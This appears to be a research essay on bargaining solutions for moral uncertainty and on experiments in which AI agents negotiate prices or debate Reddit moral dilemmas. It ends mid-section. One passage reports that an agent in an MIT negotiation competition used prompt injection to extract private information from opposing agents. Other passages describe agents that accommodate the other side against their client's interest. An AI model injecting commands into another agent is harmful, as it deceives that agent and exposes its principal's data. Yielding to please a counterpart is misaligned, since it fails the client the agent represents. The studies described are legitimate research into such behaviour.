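$$\text{choose the option that maximises} \quad \prod_i (u_i - d_i)^{p_i}$$

This version avoids some of the problems of other rules for moral uncertainty. Multiplying all of one theory's numbers by ten doesn't change the result, so bigger numbers alone don't give a theory more influence. Splitting a theory into two identical versions doesn't change the result either, because the two exponents add up to the original one. Negotiating skill has no effect, because the person calculates the result instead of sending delegates to negotiate. But if AI agents do the bargaining, their skill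 can change the weights.

Suppose that agents for views A and B, which have credences of 0.6 and 0.4, must divide a budget of 100 between two projects. Under each view, only its own project has value, and every unit spent on that project counts equally. If the agents don't agree, neither project gets anything. With the credences as bargaining weights, A's project gets 60 and B's gets 40. Now suppose that B's agent is so much better at negotiating that B's effective weight doubles, from 0.4 to 0.8. A's share falls to $0.6/1.4$ of the budget, or about 43, and B's rises to about 57, so the less credible view gets more than half of the money.

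In this example, the ratio of the shares is the ratio of the credences multiplied by the ratio of the agents' skill. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, has the same form. Doubling the skill of B's agent therefore changes the budget exactly as evidence twice as likely under B as under A would, even though nobody has found any such evidence. Evidence of that strength would raise the credence in B from 0.40 to 0.57.

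The same difference in skill may have no effect when there is a good compromise. In a case from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, two theories each have a favourite option that scores 1 by that theory's standards and 0 by the other's. A third option scores 0.7 by both. If the fallback is 0 for both theories, the compromise wins whenever the credence in the first theory is between 0.3 and 0.7. Suppose the credences are again 0.6 and 0.4, and the second theory's agent doubles its weight. The first theory then has 43% of the total weight, so the compromise still wins. The second theory's agent would have to multiply its weight by more than 3.5 to get a better result.

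Settling several questions together can create such a compromise. In another of their cases, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to spend $1 million on reducing the risk of human extinction or on helping homeless people. She has equal credence in a form of utilitarianism and in common-sense morality. Under this utilitarianism, killing one is slightly better than letting two die, but reducing extinction risk matters far more. Under common-sense morality, helping the homeless is slightly better than reducing extinction risk, but not killing matters far more.

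If she treats these as separate decisions, the solution is to toss a fair coin for each. An agent with twice its opponent's weight would raise its theory's chance of winning each toss to two in three. If she decides both questions together, the solution is to let the two die and spend the money on extinction risk, which is close to the best outcome under each theory. With Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's numbers, an agent would need more than 19 times its opponent's weight to change this result.

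Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider it a defect that the answer depends on how Jenny groups her decisions, since any grouping short of her whole life seems arbitrary. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, reply that her options should be the plans she can decide on now, and she can easily decide on both questions at once. That seems reasonable for Jenny, but when agents negotiate for different people, somebody has to decide whether to negotiate the issues together or separately, and the side with the stronger agent would benefit from taking them one at a time.

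This problem was one reason a 2019 draft of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's paper tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. The published version is more neutral. Kaczmarek and colleagues quote its conclusion that bargaining is neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

### What does a moral theory get if talks fail?

If a buyer and a seller cannot agree, the seller keeps the goods and the buyer keeps the money. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that bargaining between moral theories is only a metaphor, so there is no comparable fact about what happens when two theories fail to agree, and someone has to choose the fallback.

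They consider several candidates for the fallback and find none uniquely compelling. It could give each theory the worst available result by that theory's own standards. It could be a lottery in which each theory's chance of choosing the option equals the credence in that theory. Or it could be set independently of the theories, such as doing nothing or doing whatever is best apart from morality.

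Kaczmarek and colleagues propose property rights instead. If Jane has 50% credence in a theory, its representative owns half of the money she plans to give away and can spend that half without anyone's permission. Suppose that under one theory she should fund fertility treatment, because more happy people make the world better, and under the other she should fund contraception, because creating people harms them. Without a deal, the two donations would cancel out. Malaria nets are better than that under both theories, so the representatives agree to spend everything on nets. When the options can't be divided, the representatives own lottery tickets in proportion to credence and can make deals before the draw.

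Neither property rights nor fallbacks of zero are a neutral starting point, because the designer's choice between them also determines how much a skilled agent can gain. In the budget example, property rights give A 60 and B 40 from the start. There is no surplus to bargain over, and A can refuse any request for more, so B gains nothing from having the better agent. With fallbacks of zero, the entire budget is open to negotiation.

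A bad fallback can even outweigh a very high credence. Suppose someone has 99% credence in one theory and 1% in another, and must choose either theory's favourite option or a lottery over the two. Breakdown is no worse than losing by the unlikely theory's standards, but far worse by the likely theory's. A condition that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive implies that the unlikely theory gets its favourite option outright if, for the likely theory, the step from losing to breakdown is more than 99 times as large as the step from winning to losing. Braithwaite's pianist was in a milder version of the likely theory's position.

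### Equal skill with unequal fallbacks

Suppose now that the two agents in the budget example are equally skilled, but an outside donor has promised B's project 20 if the talks fail. A's project would get nothing. An agreement is then worth only 80 more than no agreement, and the parties divide this surplus by credence. B gets 20 to match its fallback plus 40% of the 80, for a total of 52, and A gets the other 48.

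A threat changes the terms by lowering the other side's fallback. Suppose B has no donor but can credibly threaten to do 20 units of damage to A's project if there is no deal. A's fallback is then −20, so the surplus is 120. A's 60% share of the surplus is 72, and adding the fallback of −20 leaves A with 52. B gets the remaining 40% of the surplus, which is 48.

| Situation | A's share | B's share |
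|---|---|---|
| Equal skill, fallbacks of zero | 60 | 40 |
| B's agent doubles B's weight | 43 | 57 |
| Equal skill, B has a fallback of 20 | 48 | 52 |
| Equal skill, B threatens to cost A 20 | 52 | 48 |
| Doubled weight and a fallback of 20 | 34 | 66 |

If B has both the better agent and the better fallback, giving A an equally good agent raises A's share from 34 to 48, which is still less than the 60 it would get based on credence alone. So even if every view had the same model, the result would not depend only on credence. Someone would also have to decide which fallbacks are legitimate and prevent the agents from making threats.

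B's donor may matter less if the talks can't break down by accident. When each round carries some risk of breakdown, both sides have to take the fallback into account, and B gets its 52. But if the only pressure to settle comes from delay, and B can leave and take its 20 at any time, the split stays at about 60 to 40. B would get about 40 by staying, so its threat to leave for 20 isn't credible. Binmore and colleagues therefore warn economists to choose the right fallback when they apply Nash's solution.

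### What a fixed weight leaves out

All these calculations treat skill as a fixed weight and assume that the agents do not change what anyone believes or wants, but real negotiators try to do so. If B has no donor but its agent convinces A's agent that a donor will give 20, B gets the same 52 as if the donor existed. A successful bluff about a donor who would give 29 would gain B as much as doubling its weight. Nash excluded such bluffs by assuming that both sides have full information.

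Persuasion can have a larger effect than bluffing. Suppose B's agent convinces A's that each unit spent on B's project also does half a unit of good by A's standards. If the weights are still the original credences and the fallbacks are zero, the solution now gives 20 to A's project and 80 to B's. A's agent would report no loss, because it counts the 20 plus half of the 80, which makes 60, the same as before.

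If the claim is true, B's agent has found a much better deal and A has lost nothing. If it is false, A has lost 40 of its 60 without noticing. The split is the same in both cases. A researcher who inferred the weights from it would conclude that B's agent had made B's weight six times as large, even though the weights had not changed.

The weighted solution also assumes that the parties never miss an agreement that would be better for both. If neither of Jane's representatives thinks of malaria nets, they will spend her money on projects that cancel each other out, even though they are equally matched. A weight represents only how the parties divide their gains, so it cannot represent an agent's skill at thinking of the nets, or of the soundproofing that would let both of Braithwaite's musicians play.

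## Do stronger AI agents win better terms?

When AI agents trade goods on people's behalf, the more capable agent usually gets the better price. The size of the advantage varies with the company that built the model, the side the agent represents and its instructions. Negotiating a price is very different from negotiating ethics, but researchers can measure what each side gains from a trade, which they can't yet do for moral theories.

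### A market where the agents did the haggling

The most lifelike test so far is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, the company had its Claude models buy and sell belongings for 69 employees who volunteered, each with a budget of $100. Claude first interviewed the volunteers for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what price, and how their agent should behave. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals on the company's messaging platform, and the volunteers could not step in.

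Anthropic ran this market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, the company's frontier model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The volunteers learned about this difference, and which run was real, only after they had filled in a survey. The real run was one of the all-Opus markets. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then exchanged the actual goods.

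Anthropic could estimate how much the better model was worth because the model varied at random while each person's belongings and instructions stayed the same. In the table, the p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one shown if the two models were equally good.

| What Anthropic measured | Difference with Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
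| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price a seller gets for the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price a buyer pays for the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The price effects are large for a market with a mean price of $20.05 and a median of $12, but they nearly cancel out when both sides have the stronger agent. On these estimates, an item would sell for only 23 cents more between two Opus agents than between two Haiku agents, so the price depended much more on the gap in ability between the agents than on their overall ability.

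Part of the data comes close to a swap test, in which researchers rerun a negotiation with the models switched between the sides. In the two mixed runs, 44 items were sold by Opus in one run and Haiku in the other, and Opus got $3.64 more on average. The same owner's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did.

Sellers with Opus averaged $24.18 when the buyer had Haiku and $18.63 when the buyer had Opus. That $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimated buyer effect, but the two averages cover different items, which may explain some of it. Anthropic points out that agents also chose which deals to pursue, so if Opus was better at spotting promising ones, even the more careful estimates overstate how well it bargained. That skill is useful too, but it needn't leave the other side worse off.

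The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), averaging 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 those of their Haiku run. This split could easily be due to chance, but the sample could also be too small to detect a moderate preference.

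The volunteers all worked at Anthropic, which also made both models, and the stakes were small. Some participants asked their agents to be nice because the other parties were coworkers. Anthropic also did little to make the market competitive, so a similar gap between agents might matter more, or less, among strangers with more money at stake.

### More models and other kinds of bargain

A much larger set of experiments suggests that the result extends beyond Claude. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran more than 5,000 games in which over 30 models divided up items, bargained over treaties, or decided together which public projects to fund. They measured each model's capability by its rating on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers.

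As the agents became more capable, they realised more of the value available to them jointly, but the stronger agents also took more of it from the weaker ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that choosing a more capable agent does not guarantee a Pareto improvement, which makes someone better off and nobody worse off. They place the shift from fair to exploitative play within the capability range of current frontier models.

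Whether an agent counts as "exploitative" depends on the standard of fairness. A Princeton undergraduate thesis, also called *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), uses the Nash solution for the first two games, where an agent exploits another, roughly, when it bargains as if it had more than equal weight. For the public projects, the thesis uses Lindahl cost sharing, in which people pay in proportion to how much they benefit.

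The treaty game is the one most like a negotiation between moral views. Zhang and colleagues report that its outcomes are more stable than those of the other two games when agents differ in capability. If that holds up, it would encourage anyone designing a moral parliament. But the thesis found the clearest signs of exploitation in dividing items and in diplomatic accords, while in the public-projects game the agents' main difficulty was coordinating when money was scarce. The two results are hard to reconcile, so it is too early to conclude that treaty-style bargaining protects the weaker side. In the thesis's preliminary results with more than two parties, as a parliament would have, stronger agents could keep and sometimes increase their advantage by forming coalitions or steering the group towards an obvious point of agreement.

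A stronger model is not an advantage in every setting. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* reports that results no longer improve steadily with capability when the parties' interests conflict sharply. Giving a model more test-time compute, so that it could reason longer before answering, did not reliably get it better terms.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested how AI agents haggle over the prices of consumer electronics, vehicles and real estate. The seller knew the product's wholesale cost, and the buyer had a budget. Each of nine models played both roles against every model, including itself. OpenAI's o3 did best overall, and GPT-3.5, a much older model, did worst. In a separate test with six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the larger versions got better prices as both buyers and sellers.

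Zhu and colleagues used negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, as their baseline. When they replaced the buyer with a weaker model, it paid 1% to 2% more. When they replaced the seller, it received 7% to 14% less. These are percentages of the price, so a seller who had to cover the wholesale cost lost a larger share of her profit. The figures come from only 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal, and expensive property dominates the averages, but they suggest that a weak agent costs its client more in some roles than in others.

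### When the maker matters more than the strength

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) found that ranking models predicts the winner of a negotiation when both models come from the same company but not when they come from different companies, although the shopping study and Project Deal might suggest that a ranking would work for any negotiation. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, at three levels of capability. In their game, a buyer and a seller have to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and they lose money if they delay. Only the buyer knows how strong demand will be.

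More capable models created more value. The flagship models realised 98.9% of the possible surplus, before counting the cost of delay, while the weakest tier realised 91.0%. In 19.2% of negotiations, the weakest tier also accepted contracts that lost money for one party, which the flagships never did.

Within a model family, the more capable model also took a larger share. A GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% of the surplus from a GPT-5.2 seller, while the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2% from the same seller. The split moved much more, by roughly 17 percentage points, when Liang and Xu swapped which of two models from a family did the selling.

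Capability poorly predicted which company's model got more. Alibaba's flagship Qwen model was the weakest seller of the three flagships, keeping 27% of the surplus against its rivals, while Google's Gemini took 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller. Swapping the buyer and seller roles between two companies' flagships moved the split by 7 to 18 points, about as much as swapping a strong and a weak model from the same company.

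Identical models didn't always split the surplus evenly. When a model negotiated with a copy of itself, the buyer got 40% on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Qwen. Two copies of a model have the same ability, so a difference in ability can't explain a 70–30 split. The buyer's private information could favour one side, but it was the same for all three companies, so the models must differ in how hard they bargain as buyers and as sellers. A moral parliament made up of copies of one model could have a similar problem if that model argues harder for a change than against it.

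Liang and Xu also varied the models' reasoning effort and found no statistically detectable change in the buyer's share. This agrees with what Zhang and colleagues found about test-time compute. Longer reasoning may help an agent find a good contract without helping it claim more of the proceeds, at least when it hasn't been trained to use the extra reasoning for that.

Patience had a much larger effect. Liang and Xu told each agent how quickly the value of a deal would shrink with delay, and these stated rates accounted for 90% of the variation in shares that their design produced. Patience should matter under Rubinstein's model, but the 90% figure depends on how widely Liang and Xu varied it compared with everything else.

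But they add that clients can now choose how patient their agents are. A client who has to sign by Friday can tell her agent to bargain as if it could wait until spring. Delay still hurts her, and the other side has to believe the agent can wait, but setting the agent's patience well raised clients' payoffs noticeably. Although in theory patience depends on the parties' circumstances, clients can set an AI representative's patience in its prompt, so those who write better prompts will get better terms.

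### Small models that take everything, and agents that waste what they know

Some researchers have concluded that stronger models are not better negotiators. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, had models negotiate the sale of a house that the buyer valued at $235,000 and the seller at $225,000. People given this task usually settled near $230,000. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000, which gave the seller no gain, while the smaller GPT-4.1-nano reached $228,500.

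Shah and colleagues then changed each side's time pressure and its alternatives to a deal. With background information about the house, GPT-4.1-nano's typical price was $235,000 in at least four of six versions, so its sellers took the whole surplus even when the buyer had the stronger position. Contrary to bargaining theory, both sides' alternatives had little effect on how the models bargained.

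This is weaker evidence against an advantage for strong agents than it looks, because every negotiation was between two copies of the same model. The nano buyer that gave up the whole surplus was exactly as capable as the nano seller that took it. All four models were also small or cheap versions, so it is hard to draw conclusions about the best ones. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 matched or outperformed trained business-school students in cases from an MBA negotiation course.

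The house sale helps in interpreting the other studies' percentages. The buyer and seller had only $10,000 to divide between them, about 4% of the price. A buyer who overpaid by 2%, as the weakest buyers did in the shopping experiment, would lose nearly half of that $10,000.

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) gives a better reason to doubt that agents can use the advantages they have. In the study, agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, the delivery date and the warranty. The researchers gave the buyer, the seller, both or neither a ranked list of what the other side cared about, and ran 100 negotiations for each arrangement. A skilled negotiator would use the list to give way on terms that matter little to her and ask for something valuable in return.

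The agents understood the lists, since their written reasoning identified the other side's priorities early and accurately. Yet when only the seller had the information, the buyer ended up better off and the seller worse off than when neither had it. The seller mostly used the information to accommodate the buyer. Cosentino and colleagues then made the agents state before every offer what they would give and what they wanted in return. Individual offers looked shrewder, but the final agreements were no more efficient.

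The main experiments used the same model, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, on both sides, and the researchers replicated them with DeepSeek-R1. The experiments therefore tested a difference in information, not in strength. They show that an apparent advantage may not help, or may even hurt, an agent inclined to please the other side. A different agent, such as one that simulates its opponent's replies before making an offer, might do better with the same list.

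General ability is an imperfect predictor of negotiating skill. *SidConArena* (2026) tests agents in a trading game where they must value resources, make deals and invest for later rounds. Stronger frontier models usually earned more, but a recent, generally capable model could still do badly if it lacked this combination of skills. The ranking changed somewhat when models played with different models instead of copies of themselves. So even if a designer gives every moral view a model with the same general benchmark score, some of those models may negotiate better than others.

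### Opening offers and instructions

Some of what looks like skill may come from who names a number first. In the car negotiations, Cosentino and colleagues found that the final agreement depended far more on the first price proposed than on how much the two sides valued the various terms. Consistent with this, an Opus agent in Project Deal listed a lab-grown ruby at $60, and competing buyers bid it up to $65. A Haiku agent listed the same ruby at $40 and let a buyer talk it down to $35.

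If opening offers have this much influence over moral bargains too, the view that proposes the first compromise could do better than its credence warrants, even without a more capable agent. Setting a rule for who speaks first, or choosing at random, might remove more of this distortion than giving the other side a better model.

Telling an agent to be tough had little effect in Project Deal. Items from sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining sold for about $6 more, but those sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for that, the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Aggressive sellers were not significantly more likely to make a sale, and aggressive buyers did not pay significantly less. The agents could follow instructions about style, since the cowboy stayed in character throughout.

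In another large experiment, the agents' instructions mattered a great deal. In February 2025, researchers at MIT held a competition in which people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. The agents bargained over a chair, a rental contract and a job offer in more than 180,000 negotiations. Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that many entrants expected a ruthless agent to win, but warm and empathetic agents generally did better because they kept the other side talking until there was a deal. Aggressive agents sometimes got strong terms when they reached a deal, but their talks were more likely to collapse.

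The overall winner had instructions to work through its goals, possible concessions and the other side's priorities before making any offer. One of the agents best at claiming value used prompt injection, slipping commands into its messages to get the other agent to reveal private information. This would hardly work on a person, but an AI representative can use it to win without a better case, by exploiting the same tendency to follow instructions that makes AI agents usable.

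The two experiments differ in ways that may explain their different results. In Project Deal, people could ask for an aggressive agent in a short interview, while the MIT entrants could rehearse and refine whole strategies. Project Deal was also small enough to miss a modest effect. Anthropic notes some tension between its results and a 2025 paper by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's demographic characteristics and prompting strategies affect how well their agents do. A casual request to be tough probably achieves little, but a carefully tested strategy can achieve a lot, even when both sides use the same model.

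An agent can also react to details that nobody meant as instructions. In the shopping experiment, Zhu, Sun and colleagues found that buyer agents with bigger budgets bargained less hard, although every agent had orders to get the lowest price it could. Agents with the largest budgets won discounts almost 9 percentage points smaller than those with the smallest budgets. The agents seem to have treated any price within the budget as good enough. Similarly, an agent representing a moral view might settle for the least that view could accept if its prompt describes that minimum.

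### From prices to moral views

These results support the premise that skill matters, at least when representatives trade. In several kinds of bargain, changing only the model or its instructions changed who got what. But merit does not determine a correct price. If the owner of the folding bike would take $30 for it and the buyer would pay $70, every price in between leaves both better off. A sale at $65 instead of $38 may be hard on the buyer, but it is not a mistake about what the bike is worth.

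In the earlier example, where views with credences of 0.6 and 0.4 divide a budget, the division can be right or wrong, so a shift caused by the agents is an error. The experiments on goods cannot show how often such errors would happen, because neither side had a better case that might have held out against the stronger agent. It remains possible that good moral reasons are harder to bargain away than small amounts of money.

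The experiments do give a rough idea of how large the errors might be. Take the 17-point swing that Liang and Xu found within families, and suppose that the stronger model gets 58.5% of the surplus in either role. It then bargains as if it had

$$\frac{0.585}{0.415} \approx 1.4$$

times the weight of the weaker one. If the view with a credence of 0.4 had the stronger agent, its share of the budget would rise from 40% to about 48%. It would need 1.5 times the weight to draw level with the more credible view. Where two equally credible views would otherwise toss a coin, the same advantage would raise one side's chance of winning from 50% to almost 59%. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's cases with a good compromise, it would be far too small to change anything.

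A supply contract is a poor stand-in for a moral budget, so these figures give only a rough sense of scale. They suggest that a typical gap between AI models on the market would bias many close decisions but overturn few lopsided ones.

Markets offer two protections that negotiations over ethics lack. First, a firm can run a simple check that rejects any contract priced below cost, and Liang and Xu recommend one for weaker models. No formula can detect the moral equivalent, such as a deontologist's agent agreeing to something that deontology forbids. Second, people who buy and sell can compare prices, although in Project Deal they still did not notice that their agent had done badly. Someone whose agent had bargained away part of her moral outlook would have less evidence that it had done so.

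Claude presumably has no opinion about what a broken bicycle should cost, so it can haggle for whichever side it represents. But on moral questions, a model's own leanings may affect when it concedes.

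## What decides who gives way when AI models argue about right and wrong?

Which AI model gives way in a moral argument depends heavily on how readily each one changes its verdict and on which one speaks first. Models of similar ability differ greatly in how readily they change their verdicts and in how much speaking order affects them. It is still unclear how much a difference in ability adds to these effects, because the most relevant experiments did not isolate it.

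### A thousand disputes from Reddit

The most direct evidence comes from *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025). Three models from early 2025 (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash) debated 1,000 posts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit community where people describe a personal conflict and ask who was in the wrong. Sachdeva and van Nuenen chose the posts that had divided human commenters most.

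For each post, a model had to blame the poster, the other party, both or neither, or say it needed more information. It also had to explain its verdict. The instructions told the models that the correct verdict mattered most and that they should not switch verdicts just to reach agreement.

These models had no assigned view to defend, so the experiment shows which model's moral judgement prevails when each is free to change its position.

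Sachdeva and van Nuenen compared two protocols. In synchronous debate, both models give a verdict at the same time. If they disagree, each receives the other's verdict and explanation and both answer again, for up to four rounds. In round-robin debate, the models take turns, so the second model has the first model's verdict when it answers.

In synchronous debate, GPT-4.1 rarely changed its opening verdict, doing so in 3.1% of the dilemmas against Claude and 0.6% against Gemini. Claude changed its verdict in 28.2% of its debates with GPT-4.1, and Gemini in 41.2%. When Claude and Gemini debated each other, they changed their verdicts at similar rates, 34.1% for Claude and 33.3% for Gemini.

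GPT-4.1 and Gemini disagreed at first about 464 dilemmas and later agreed on 290 of them. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only six debates, so at least 284 of those agreements were on its opening verdict. By the same reasoning, at least 214 of the 245 later agreements between GPT-4.1 and Claude were on GPT-4.1's opening verdict.

In its opening verdicts, GPT-4.1 cleared the poster and blamed the other party in 79% of dilemmas in one set of debates and 85% in the other, while Claude and Gemini did so in 51% to 56%. Gemini blamed the poster alone about a third of the time, and GPT-4.1 about 4% of the time. Because GPT-4.1 rarely moved, the verdicts it shared with either partner were much like its own opening ones. The poster is the person telling the story, so a mediation service built on such a pair might favour whoever described the dispute.

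Whether GPT-4.1 held out depended on when it spoke, which should not have mattered if it held out because it had better reasons. These results don't show that GPT-4.1 was wrong, because the dilemmas have no agreed answer and a wiser model would also change its verdict less often than its partners.

### The same model gives way when it speaks second

When the models took turns, Claude and GPT-4.1 agreed within the first round almost 90% of the time if Claude spoke first, but only 40% of the time if GPT-4.1 did. They had agreed on 66% of the dilemmas without seeing each other's verdicts. So GPT-4.1 seems to have accepted many verdicts from Claude that it would not have reached on its own, although it almost never did so in synchronous debate. Gemini gave way as readily as GPT-4.1 when it spoke second, whichever model it followed.

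When all three models took turns, they agreed in nearly every debate, but the speaking order affected what they agreed on. When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last, they found the poster not at fault in over 70% of dilemmas. GPT-4.1 lost this influence when Claude spoke second instead.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen summarise these patterns with a statistical model. Inertia is a model's tendency to keep its earlier verdict, and conformity is its tendency to adopt verdicts that others have voiced. When model $m$ judges dilemma $d$ in round $r$, the probability that it gives verdict $v$ is proportional to $e^{z_v}$, where

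$$z_v = \theta_{mv} + \phi_{dv} + \alpha_m \mathbf{1}[v = v_{m,r-1}] + \gamma_{\text{prev},m}\, n_v^{\text{prev}} + \gamma_{\text{within},m}\, n_v^{\text{within}}$$

Here $\theta_{mv}$ is how much the model favours that verdict in general, and $\phi_{dv}$ is how much the dilemma itself favours it. The term $\mathbf{1}[v = v_{m,r-1}]$ equals 1 if the model gave the same verdict in the previous round and 0 otherwise, so $\alpha_m$ measures the model's inertia. The two counts $n_v$ are how often the verdict came up in previous rounds and earlier in the current round, and the two $\gamma$ coefficients measure how strongly the model conforms to each.

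Raising $e$ to the power of a coefficient gives the factor by which it multiplies the odds of a verdict:

| Model | Model gave this verdict last round | Each time it came up in previous rounds | Each time it came up earlier this round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 1.30 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.47 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 0.99 | 5.21 |

Suppose a model would otherwise find two verdicts equally attractive. Last round it cleared the poster, and this round the other model has just blamed her. If we ignore the small effect of previous rounds, GPT-4.1 switches with a probability of

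$$\frac{9.20}{9.20 + 8.31} \approx 0.53$$

Gemini switches its verdict with a probability of about 0.65 and Claude with about 0.19. GPT-4.1 is the least likely of the three to switch when no other model has spoken yet that round, repeating its verdict with a probability of about 0.89. When another model has spoken first, it switches about half the time.

The formula may overstate how much giving a verdict makes GPT-4.1 likely to repeat it. It has no term for a model's view of a particular dilemma, so it also counts as inertia when a model repeats a verdict it would have reached from scratch. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen had each model judge the dilemmas alone, GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict as in its opening round about 86% of the time, compared with 71% to 78% for Claude and about 54% for Gemini. The models rank in the same order for inertia.

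Gemini's verdicts depended on whether it was in a debate, even before it had read anything from its opponent. It cleared the poster in about 27% of dilemmas when judging alone, but in about 51% in the opening round of a debate.

Speaking order doesn't affect every stubborn model in the same way. DeepSeek-V3.2, which Sachdeva and van Nuenen tested later, cleared the poster of blame in 91% of dilemmas and had slightly more inertia than GPT-4.1. But hearing a verdict in the current round roughly halved the odds that DeepSeek would choose it. So a designer who makes GPT-4.1 speak second to restrain it can't expect the same rule to restrain DeepSeek.

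These results broaden the objection to AI negotiation beyond skill, the subject of its first premise. Stubbornness is not obviously a skill and speaking order certainly isn't one, yet both can change a verdict while the merits of the case stay the same.

### Did the models persuade each other?

A model that changes its verdict may have been persuaded by the other model's reasons, or it may just have gone along. Sachdeva and van Nuenen looked for signs of persuasion in the values that the models appealed to. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labeled each explanation with up to five values from a list of 48 that included personal autonomy and child welfare.

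GPT-4.1 appealed more often than its partners to personal boundaries, autonomy and honest communication, while Claude and Gemini put more weight on empathy and constructive dialogue. Sachdeva and van Nuenen then counted how often a model inherited a value, meaning that it changed its verdict and then used a value that only its opponent had used in the first round. Claude and Gemini often inherited values of personal liberty from GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 most often inherited empathy and understanding, but it changed its verdict so rarely that no inheritance from Gemini was statistically detectable.

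The explanations also became more alike when two models reached agreement. Sachdeva and van Nuenen measured this as the fraction of the values in either explanation that appeared in both. For GPT-4.1 and Gemini, the average fraction rose from 0.27 to 0.42 in debates that moved from disagreement to agreement, but only from 0.23 to 0.27 in debates that never reached agreement.

This is as consistent with rationalisation as with persuasion. A model that has switched sides must justify its new verdict, and it can reuse the justification its opponent has just given. To tell the two apart, researchers could show a model a verdict without reasons and see whether it switches as often.

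The models' instructions also affected how readily they gave way. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen told them to prioritize convincing their opponent, they changed their verdicts less, and the share of debates without agreement rose from 9% to 18% for Claude and GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 24% for GPT-4.1 and Gemini. This version is closest to a negotiation between representatives, and it suggests that real representatives would deadlock more often than these judges. When the models were told to value agreement as much as correctness, they all changed their verdicts more often, but GPT-4.1 remained the least flexible.

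Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each debate only once and warn that newer models, which reason before answering, may behave differently. The finding that a model can yield much more often under one debate protocol than another is therefore more important than GPT-4.1's exact rates.

### Does a more capable model hold out longer?

Sachdeva and van Nuenen describe their three main models as similar in capability, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of a capability gap. They also tested two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 against those models. The small version, with 8 billion parameters, changed its verdict in 45% of dilemmas, more than any other model. Yet it failed to reach agreement in 28% to 31% of debates, compared with 8% to 15% for the version with 70 billion. In about a fifth of its failed debates, the small model changed its verdict but still didn't agree with its opponent. It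 was less steady, but this doesn't mean stronger models reliably won it over.

An older study, *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (Huang, Pi and Mougan, 2024), varied both the persuader and the listener, pairing eight models on 100 ambiguous moral scenarios with two possible actions each. The listener chose an action, and the persuader then argued for the other one. Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B changed their choices in almost half of the scenarios, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were much harder to persuade.

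The models differed far more in how easily others persuaded them than in how well they persuaded others. Huang and colleagues could not tell whether a model's size predicted its resistance to persuasion, partly because they did not know how big Claude 3 Haiku was. They also found that persuasion largely failed when the right choice was clear. Llama 3.1 70B shifted the probability of Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 0.49 on average in ambiguous scenarios, but by only 0.06 in clear ones. This is somewhat reassuring, but people are more likely to want a negotiation about the ambiguous cases.

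*Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern outside ethics. Seven open-weight models judged whether texts were positive, whether remarks were sarcastic and whether common-sense claims were true. Each model then saw a disagreeing model's answer and explanation and judged again. How far its judgement shifted depended more on the model itself than on the model it disagreed with. Larger models looked more persuasive overall, but mostly because they shifted the judgements of copies of themselves. When a large and a small model from the same family were paired, the large one had no consistent advantage.

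Laustsen and colleagues also found that a model can be consistent and still easy to sway. Google's Gemma 3 27B gave the same answer all ten times for 99.95% of the sarcasm items, yet its average shift towards a disagreeing model was 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. So GPT-4.1's consistent opinions on the Reddit dilemmas probably don't fully explain why it held out in synchronous debate.

If agents representing people's moral views behave like this, a client may gain more from an agent that is hard to persuade than from an eloquent one. A capable model could be either, so although more capable agents usually got better terms in price bargaining, we can't assume that they will also give way less often in moral arguments.

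### Equal models can still shift the verdict

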